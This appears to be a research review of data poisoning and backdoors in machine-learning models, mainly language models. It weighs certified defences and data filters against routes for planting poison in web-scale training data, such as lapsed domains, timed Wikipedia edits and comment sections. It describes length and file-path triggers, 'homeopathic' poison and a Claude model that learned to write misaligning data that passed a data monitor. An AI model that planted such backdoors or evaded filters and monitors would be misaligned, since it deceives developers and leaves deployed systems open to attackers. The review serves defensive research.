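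Diffuse poison would therefore probably violate the assumption, though this follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. A trigger made of ordinary content, such as a hat, is more likely to satisfy it, as long as the model learns a strong enough response from the poisoned samples.

### Certified defences

A certified defence makes an assumption about the amount of poison and none about its appearance. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, worked out a guarantee for voting among models trained on separate parts of the data. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part according to the sample's own content, so adding or removing one can change only one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against

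ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

added or removed samples. Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40. Each poisoned sample can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so nine added samples leave the vote at 51 to 49 and a tenth ties it. The prediction is therefore safe against nine added samples, for example from newly published pages, or ten if the original winner also wins ties. Editing existing pages alters samples instead. Each alteration counts as removing one sample and adding another, which can affect two models, so the same vote is safe against only four alterations, or five if the original winner wins ties.

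The developer needs neither a trigger nor clean data to compute this guarantee, which covers both red squares and diffuse poison. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it protects inputs with a backdoor trigger only if the trigger would not have worked on a model trained on clean data. For example, if the trigger is a tennis ball, the vote on a picture containing one may be stable and still be "tennis ball".

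The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used 50 models with about 1,000 pictures each. The vote was right 70% of the time, and for half of the test pictures it was both right and guaranteed to stay the same if up to nine training samples were added or removed. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the median guarantee to five samples. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, so 3,000 models trained on them reached 93% accuracy with a median guarantee of 509 samples.

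A guarantee against nine poisoned pictures covers the five-picture BadNets attack in *Pick your Poison* but not the stronger twenty-picture attack. Later work such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the guarantees by using each sample in several models, but further gains may be small. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, though this depends on an unproved conjecture.

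### Certificates from 2026 and realistic amounts of poison

Some of the largest recent guarantees cover only label poisoning, a narrower attack. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels it takes to flip each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. For very wide networks on CIFAR-10, this gave a median guarantee of 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000, so more models are not always better. Levine and Feizi had reached a higher median, 392, with a different kind of classifier. Both results assume that the images are trustworthy, so they do not cover clean-label poison or poisoned pretraining text.

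*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers backdoors directly. Its method trains each model on a random sample of the data, which leaves out most of the poison, and adds random noise to hide small changes in the rest. On the easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the method guaranteed correct classification of over 45% of test images when up to 2% of the training images were poisoned. An earlier method gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. But the new guarantee applies only if the attacker changes each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is equivalent to turning one black pixel white. The method also requires 1,000 to 10,000 models.

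*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, which then voted on each answer. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to make the vote produce a particular wrong tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy.

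The guarantees were much weaker in a second test, which used 20 copies trained on human preferences. With basic voting and nine poisoned examples, the first word fragment of an answer was guaranteed to stay the same for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. But voting can protect beyond its guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on a single model and less than 6% of the time with voting.

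A median guarantee of 249 is close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used against models of several sizes, but they put theirs in the pretraining data. A guarantee against 250 added documents would take about 500 models, even if every model agreed. The largest model in that study trained on roughly 260 billion tokens, so each of the 500 would get about half a billion. Training them all need not take more compute than one ordinary run, but they would be far less capable, and every answer would require running all 500. Ghitu and Wicker avoid training each model from scratch by starting every copy from the same pre-trained model, so their guarantee doesn't cover poison in that model's pretraining data.

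## Experiments that plant poison in web-scale pretraining data

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison directly into a dataset they controlled, but an outsider has to get it there through the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten popular datasets an outsider could have changed by buying lapsed domain names and making well-timed edits.

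### How outsiders can place content

Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, because the images would take up too much storage or belong to other people. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can choose what images its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues found that, for less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images each. The researchers also bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

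Someone who buys a domain that hosts a dataset's images can change the images but not their captions. To test whether that is enough to poison a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model gave one chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. An attack meant to get a harmless image classified as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. Both attacks target particular images and need no trigger, so a fixed-trigger benchmark would not cover them.

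An attacker can poison Wikipedia training data by editing pages just before a snapshot is taken. Volunteers revert most vandalism within hours, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever a page contains at that moment. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, because the snapshot schedule was predictable, an attacker could have placed bad edits in 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% for other languages. They concede that edit limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

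Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts its share at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models. Corrupting 6.5% of the Wikipedia articles would poison about 0.004% of the corpus, which is still about 4,400 documents in every 100 million.

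Graf and colleagues studied a much wider entry point, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They worked on stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, rather than live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The researchers replaced those comments with planted text, 71.9% of which survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, the share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. The true number of pages may be higher, because some sites block automated comments in ways that can't be detected from a stored page.

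### Protections that do not look for a pattern

Carlini and colleagues proposed an integrity check to guard against lapsed domains. The dataset's publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and lists it beside the image's address. The downloading software computes the hash again and discards any image whose hash does not match.

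To counter timed edits, they proposed that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a while and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, moderators would catch 90% of bad edits with a one-day wait, compared with 50% with a five-minute wait. Snapshotting the pages in random order over 24 hours would also help, because an attacker could no longer predict when to make an edit.

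Neither protection depends on recognising a trigger. A hash check rejects a swapped picture whether or not it contains a trigger such as a red square, so its effectiveness doesn't depend on benchmark results carrying over. But it cannot detect pictures poisoned before the publisher computed the hashes. The delay helps only with edits that a moderator would recognise as bad, and Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could make changes that look valid to people.

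A strict hash check would also have discarded 62% of the CC3M images still online in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Carlini and colleagues attribute such mismatches to harmless changes like resizing. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

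Dataset publishers have adopted the hashes unevenly. Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added them after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added optional hash checking to the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still came without hashes. Hashes help only if downloaders check them, and many don't. Two older collections of face photographs included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. The researchers also notified Wikipedia of the problem, but their paper reports no change to its snapshots.

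Neither protection suits Common Crawl, which supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. Web pages change all the time, so there is no trusted original to compare them with, and no moderator reviews the whole web.

### What ordinary curation lets through

Developers filter Common Crawl heavily for quality. To test whether this also removes poison, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, reproduced four public curation pipelines and ran poisoned documents from three published attacks through filters, alongside the clean originals. The pipelines barely distinguished the poisoned documents from the clean ones. One of the attacks used a rare word in film reviews, the standard trigger in text benchmarks. Only a perplexity filter, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, penalised that word. The public pipelines do not include such a filter, so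 even poison that a standard tool can detect may reach the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from tools that opponents of AI have deployed on real websites. One service gives crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Human annotators found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code, yet 93.6% of the code passed the curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Another tool feeds crawlers endless pages of computer-generated text to waste their time. Only 16.4% of this text passed at first, but a small change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%. The filters selected documents by their form, so poison that looks ordinary can pass.

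Some developers also have a language model rewrite scraped text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived. A developer who tested rewriting only on conspicuous poison would have overestimated how well it protects against poisoning.

### Whether the count or the share matters

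How much poison a filter can safely miss depends on how much the attack needs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

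Two further experiments had the same result. In one, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made little difference.

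These were simple behaviours with fixed triggers. Souly and colleagues did not test any filters or check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The count may also matter for some poison without a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on web text that included planted comments favouring one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. They set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share gave larger models more poisoned tokens, and the shares can be converted to counts. The table lists some of the results in order of the number of poisoned tokens. The last column gives the rise in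 preference over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model parameters | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
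| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

When poison made up 0.001% of the training data, the effect was almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. Models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, even when the poison's share of the data differed tenfold. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would produce much the same pattern. The poison was quite repetitive, since each experiment used only 40 short texts. Clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the largest model, reducing the rise to about 3 points.

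For other kinds of poison the share matters, as Draganov and colleagues found with their diffuse poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied untargeted poison that makes a language model worse in general. They corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

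Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a changed with model size and training length. Under this law, removing any of the poison reduces the damage, and removing half divides it by 2^a. Adding clean data also reduces the damage by diluting the poison, though dilution did not work against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

If an attack instead needs a minimum number of documents T, and the attacker gets M into the corpus, the filter must catch at least

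1 − T/M

of them. For the gibberish backdoor, T is somewhere between 100 and 250. Against 250 planted documents, a filter that caught 60% would leave 100, which was too few. Against 2,500, it would have to catch 96% to leave the same number, and against 25,000, 99.6%. A mediocre filter is therefore still useful, because it forces the attacker to place more poison. One that catches 90% multiplies the required number by ten. Using the estimate for comment sections, the attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000.

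Because the number of poisoned examples matters, the standard image benchmarks also look a little more realistic. Their poisoning rates are far too high for a web scrape, but their counts on CIFAR-10 range from 50 to 5,000 images, which includes 250. They lack the vast amount of clean data that would surround the poison in a web scrape.

### File paths and rare strings as triggers

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which the model runs a command that lets the attacker's code onto the machine when the trigger appears. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and made 0.1% of the tokens poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer, first through instruction tuning, then training on human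 preferences, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

One trigger was a rare string of symbols. The other, an ordinary-content trigger, was any file path containing a certain company's name. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs. Hu and colleagues tried each request 32 times, and in the middle columns an attack counts as successful if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once.

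| Model parameters | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 | 50.9 | 1.8 |

Text benchmarks usually use rare strings as triggers, but in this experiment the rare string was much weaker than the file path. The file-path trigger also worked just as well with exact paths that had never appeared in the poison. Even if a defence removed every rare-string backdoor on a benchmark, that result would not show whether it works against the file-path trigger.

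The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the triggers reached the agent in different ways. The file path was part of the user's request, typically to set up software, and downloading and running a script is a natural response to that. The rare string came in a note attached to an unrelated task, and Hu and colleagues had excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Moving the string into the task changed little (12.5% for the largest model), but they did not test both triggers in the same kind of request, so some of the gap may come from the requests. The ASR also varied a lot between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the file path in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

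Clean training did not remove the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the ASR for the file path was 92.0% after instruction tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on normal tasks and almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger.

This attack needed much more poison than the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. All five runs with 250 documents had an ASR of zero after the clean training. With 2,500, the ASR was 1.4% for the rare string in the largest model and 0.1% or less in three runs with smaller models. With 50,000, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. Hu and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, and the results are too erratic to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. But they suggest that 250 documents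 is not a general threshold, and that a backdoor may need more poison if it involves a complex behaviour or has to survive later training.

Hu and colleagues discuss defences but did not test any. They argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and that an ordinary trigger described in ordinary prose gives a filter little to detect. That may be too pessimistic for this attack, because the poison consistently paired the trigger with a command pointing to the same web address. A filter that looked for unfamiliar addresses recurring across unrelated documents might find it, but diffuse poison would not have such a marker.

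They consider it more practical to control what the agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. Like a hash check, this does not require knowing the trigger, but it protects only against harmful actions and would not stop a model from favouring one company in its answers.

### The base-rate problem

In the earlier example of 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, suppose that a filter catches all the poison. If it also flags 6% of clean documents by mistake, it discards 6 million of them, and only one flagged document in about 24,000 is poisoned. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it discards 10,000 clean documents, and one flagged document in 41 is poisoned. In general, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is

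tM / [tM + f(N − M)]

where N is the number of documents, M the number of poisoned ones, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.00025%. CIFAR-10 is too small to show whether a detector is that good. At this rate, a detector would make on average one mistake in every eight passes over a clean dataset of 50,000 images.

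A false positive rate of about 6% is realistic for a recent filter. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image-text data that looks for repeated phrases and for captions that fit poorly with those of similar images. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. If those rates held in the corpus above, it would miss four poisoned documents and discard 5.4 million clean ones. The filter also removed data from corpora that contained no poison, and missed poison from attackers who knew how it worked.

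A filter can protect a model even if nearly everything it flags is clean. Someone who only wants a safe model does not need to know which of the discarded documents were poisoned, and ordinary curation discards far more than 6% of a corpus. In the study by Graf and colleagues, only 7.2% of extracted pages with ordinary comments passed the quality filters. Researchers have removed 10% of CC3M without harming the model trained on the rest. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, the four that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor.

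The harm from filtering out 6% of a web corpus depends on which documents the filter removes. Losing a random 6% would hardly matter, but poison filters tend to flag unusual documents, which could include much of the text in a small language or on a rare subject. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that filtering web data can erase the experiences of marginalised people.

Attribution, which means finding out who planted the poison and why, requires a much lower false positive rate. At a minute per document, one person would need about a month to read 10,000 flagged documents and around 50 years to read 6 million. A language model could read them much faster, but it might not recognise the poison. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the deliberate errors in poisoned text and code, the models' agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where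 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

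## Tests of defences on poison with no fixed pattern

The most direct test of whether a filter's score carries over is to run it on both a fixed trigger and diffuse poison. Draganov and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data for language models. Two filters that caught every sample containing a known trigger word caught fewer than 6% of the diffuse poison samples.

### The same filters on a trigger word and on diffuse poison

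The trigger data came from BackdoorLLM, whose fixed triggers include an invented word. The diffuse poison was the set of ordinary-looking answers that made models favour the United Kingdom, along with similar sets for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin.

The first filter looks for words that are unusually common in the suspect data. For each word w, it computes

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect data) / [f(w, reference data) + 1/n]

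where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, n is the size of the reference dataset, and the term 1/n prevents division by zero. The filter removes every sample that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5% of a separate clean dataset. In the uninformed version, the reference was an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. In the informed version, it was a clean counterpart of the poisoned dataset, which no real defender would have.

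The second filter is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini. In the uninformed version, it reads up to 1,000 samples, describes any suspicious themes, and checks every sample against that description. In the informed version, Draganov and colleagues tell it the target, the attack method and the signs to look for.

The table gives the percentage of samples that each filter flagged. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

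| Filter | Trigger word (poisoned samples) | United Kingdom | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism | Clean data (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, uninformed | 100 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Word frequency, informed | – | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | – |
| Language model, uninformed | 100 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Language model, informed | – | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | – |

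On the trigger data, the false positive rate was 0% for the word filter and 6% for the language model. The language model's false positives lacked the trigger word but showed other kinds of bad behaviour, so a developer might have wanted to remove them anyway.

On the diffuse poison, the word filter flagged about as many samples as it would in clean data, and in many of those the most suspicious content was computer code. The uninformed language model did worse than chance, flagging 7.8% of clean samples and at most 1.2% of poisoned ones, so in an even mixture most of what it removed would have been clean. Both filters had scored 100% on the trigger word, so a developer could not have used that test to choose between them.

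### How much of the bias remained

Draganov and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma-3 and the open model OLMo-2 on the filtered data. The table gives the ASR on questions about favourites, averaged over the four models and four targets.

| Defence | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Removing 10% of samples at random | 56 |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 52 |
| Word frequency, informed | 53 |
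| Language model, uninformed | 53 |
| Language model, informed | 48 |
| Rewriting every answer | 36 |

Models trained on clean data named the target less than 1% of the time. Removing samples at random should not have strengthened the attack, so the rise from 51% to 56% roughly shows how much these averages vary by chance. By that standard, none of the filters had a clear effect. Having GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer reduced the bias but left most of it in place.

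Older detectors that look for outliers or clusters did no better. Draganov and colleagues tried Spectral Signatures and three others (Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest) on the data for GPT-4.1 Mini. Averaged over the four targets, the ASR was between 50% and 63% after filtering with these detectors, compared with 60% after random removal. Spectral Signatures usually represents each sample with a model trained on the suspect data, but this test used a general-purpose text model.

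The figures for ASR after filtering have a more serious problem. Every sample in these datasets was poisoned, so an outlier detector had no clean majority against which the poison could stand out. A filter that removed 5% of the samples also left a dataset that was still 100% poisoned. The attack's success depends on the share of samples that are poisoned, as 2,000 poisoned samples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. A filter could therefore have weakened the attack only by removing the most potent samples or nearly all of them. The detection rates are better evidence against the filters than the ASR is.

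Another experiment used a dataset of 50,000 samples, half clean and half poisoned. It planted a conditional version of the bias, in which the model favours Catholicism when a question mentions Reagan. This attack also survived the informed language-model filter and the rewriting. However, an outsider could plant only a far smaller share of poison in a web scrape, and the effect weakens as clean data is added, so poison of this kind might do little there even if nobody filtered it.

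The study is also limited to fine-tuning on short answers, and most conditions had a single training run. The researchers thought the samples looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

### Covert data that filters did catch

A filter set up with knowledge of an attack can catch poison that has no trigger word. Draganov and colleagues ran their two informed filters, a word filter and a language model, on two datasets from earlier research that change a model's behaviour through harmless-looking content. One is a set of facts that leads a model to take on the persona of Hitler. Both filters caught all of it, with false positive rates below 0.1%. The other dataset concerns Israeli dishes. The word filter missed all of it, while the language model caught all of it with no false positives.

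They also reconstructed two datasets in which innocent-looking answers follow a secret code. Each had 1,035 coded samples and 1,035 clean ones. GPT-5, a stronger model than the one in the main tests, removed every coded sample and kept every clean one. The test was easy because the filter had the full codebook and the clean samples were ordinary multiple-choice questions that looked quite different from the coded ones.

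In the coded datasets, the researchers' knowledge of the attack gave them a rule for judging each sample on its own: check whether the answer matches the codebook. The informed filter had just as much information about the pro-British data, but one of the samples it flagged was a list of fruits that included blackcurrants, which is weak evidence of poisoning. Whatever influences the model in that dataset seems to be spread across so many samples that it is rarely detectable in any one of them.

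Other methods look for harmful samples by their effect on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to predict from the training data how a model will misbehave, and then to choose which samples to drop. On UltraChat, a real set of training conversations, this often reduced misalignment, measured by multiple-choice questions on 15 kinds of failure. It did at least as well as the alternatives on all four models tested, tying on one with a classifier that lacked the forecasts. UltraChat had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, so the method found harmful samples that the filter had missed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that data attribution, which estimates how much each training sample contributed to a given behaviour, can find the samples that make a model misaligned.

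Neither method needs a visible marker in the text. But a developer has to name the behaviour to trace it, and general misalignment is easier to think of than a fondness for one country. Also, nobody had designed the samples in the UltraChat result to get past a filter.

### A test with 2% poison

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on a more realistic mixture. In their scenario, a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by the public. The attacker's contributions look like ordinary exchanges about mathematics, but they make the fine-tuned model more likely to repeat questions that other people contributed. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones to give the filters a large clean majority to work with.

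They scored the filters on F1, which combines two quantities:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the true positive rate. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter that flagged 2% of these examples at random would have an F1 of about 0.02.

The researchers tried three detectors of unusual text, each on the requests, the answers and both together, plus a language model that rated the quality and safety of each example. The best F1 score was 0.378, from a detector called CVDD applied to the answers, and the next best was 0.139. CVDD flagged about 100 examples, of which about 38 were poisoned (precision 0.369, recall 0.388). Five of the ten setups caught no poisoned examples, and the language model's selections were no better than random.

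Even 0.378 slightly overstates the filter's performance, because the researchers set it to flag 2% of the data, knowing that 2% was poisoned. They did not retrain a model on the filtered data, but catching 38 of the 100 poisoned examples would probably not have stopped the attack, since in a separate test on one model, 50 were enough to let an attacker recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

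The poisoned requests did, however, all follow one template. The researchers removed duplicate text before running the detectors, which may have hidden the best clue. One detector had a precision of 0.020 and a recall of 0.400 on the requests. Those figures would fit if removing duplicates had reduced the 100 poisoned requests to about five distinct ones and the detector had found two of them. If so, counting repeated requests might have exposed the attack, at least until the attacker started to vary the wording.

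Furukawa and Oprea also did not run their filters on a fixed trigger. The filters missed most of this poison, but the results don't show that they would have done better on a fixed-trigger benchmark.

### Missing pattern or prior screening

Draganov and colleagues compare a fixed trigger with diffuse poison, but their two datasets also differ because they screened the diffuse poison before testing any filter. They removed every sample that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, and every sample that GPT-5.1-mini flagged for any sign of the bias in any of three readings. They then tested the same model as the filter.

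The low detection rate is therefore partly a result of the screening. The figures of 0.1% to 5.8% largely reflect how often the model, given a somewhat different prompt, flags a sample it has already passed three times. Nobody screened the trigger data this way, and the trigger word would be very unlikely to have passed if they had. To tell how much the screening lowered the rate, one would need the same filter's detection rate on the unscreened poison, or a test with a filter unlike the one used for screening.

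Draganov and colleagues ran one test of the second kind. They trained a classifier on labelled samples of clean text and all four kinds of poison. It chose the right one of the five classes about 30% of the time according to the main text, or 40% according to an appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. The poison therefore differed from clean text, but the difference was slight even for a classifier trained on thousands of examples. Removing everything labelled as poison cut the ASR on GPT-4.1 Mini to zero for Stalin, the target the classifier recognised best, but left the ASR between 34% and 56% for the other three.

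Another experiment suggests that the screening removed little of what makes the poison work. The researchers trained models on a different, unscreened dataset that openly praised the target. These models acquired a weaker bias, with an ASR of at most 26% even when answers naming a similar target also counted. Open praise is easy to detect, but here it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong effect.

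Anthropic had similarly suggested in 2025 that filtering may be insufficient, even in principle, to stop models from picking up traits from another model's unrelated-looking output, because the signal seems to lie in subtle statistical patterns rather than explicit content. Furukawa and Oprea's results suggest the same, since they chose their poison for its effect on a stand-in model and there is no sign that they tuned it to pass the filters.

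So the missing pattern probably accounts for much of the failure, while the screening makes the language-model filter look worse than it would against poison that was never tested against a filter. Detection rates on screened poison are still the relevant ones for an adaptive attacker, who would screen the poison too and could use the same commercially available models as the defender. In a deliberately one-sided test in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model that could practise against a data monitor eventually wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made a small model misaligned.

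### Poison that works only when mixed with clean data

All the filters above judge a sample by its own content or by how it compares with the rest of the data. A developer might instead train a small model on a suspect batch and check how it behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poison that would pass this test. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, none containing any German, and the model still answered in English. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the user's name was Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

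With the dataset size fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned (an attack success rate of 59%) and absent when all of them were. A test on fully poisoned data, like the main tests of Draganov and colleagues, would have missed this attack.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that in the poisoned data, the name and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so the model has no reason to connect the planted behaviour with the name. Clean lists from other users show that the task alone does not call for it. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

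L = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)]

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the name, and a is much the smaller. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned samples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean samples.

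This attack needs a trigger. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. A common first name is an ordinary-content trigger, and a filter that compared samples by name might find it. The clean data also has to resemble the poison. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the ASR was zero. Once the poison became extremely rare, adding more clean data began to weaken the backdoor. The experiments covered two small language models and a classifier of handwritten digits, but not pretraining. In the classifier, the same effect raised the success rate from 10% to 61%.

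Clean data weakened the bias that Draganov and colleagues planted, strengthened this backdoor, and had little effect on the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A defence tested at one ratio of clean to poisoned data may therefore face a stronger or weaker attack at another, depending on the kind of poison.

### A trigger that is not in the words

Some backdoors have a simple, consistent cue that existing defences do not look for. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave when the input exceeds a certain length. The wording does not reveal the trigger, and 90 poisoned samples were enough for an average ASR of 91%.

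They tested three defences, including ONION and BAIT. ONION deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability. At its most aggressive setting it cut the ASR from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT, which searches for outputs that a model is abnormally likely to produce, flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones.

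STRIP mixes the input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. It measures this by entropy, which is near zero if the answer never changes. The backdoor activated at 90 tokens and STRIP added about 60, so inputs of 65 to 70 tokens ended up well over that length. Their entropy was 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model, which is a clear sign of a backdoor. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens mostly stayed near or below 90 tokens after mixing. Their entropy was 1.04, compared with 0.98 for the clean model, which gave STRIP almost no evidence of a backdoor. A tester who used only the longer inputs would have reported that STRIP works.

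Wen and colleagues stress that the backdoor is not inherently undetectable. A defender who thought to test length could vary an input's length while keeping its meaning constant, and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Adding 100 clean samples above the length limit to the training data left the ASR at 95%, but a web corpus would contain millions of such samples, and the study did not test that scale.

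### Questioning the trained model

A bias without a trigger is hard to find in the data, but it is always active in the trained model, so an auditor may detect it by asking the right question. Ordinary questions don't reveal behaviour that depends on a fixed trigger, although the trigger itself is easy to find in the data.

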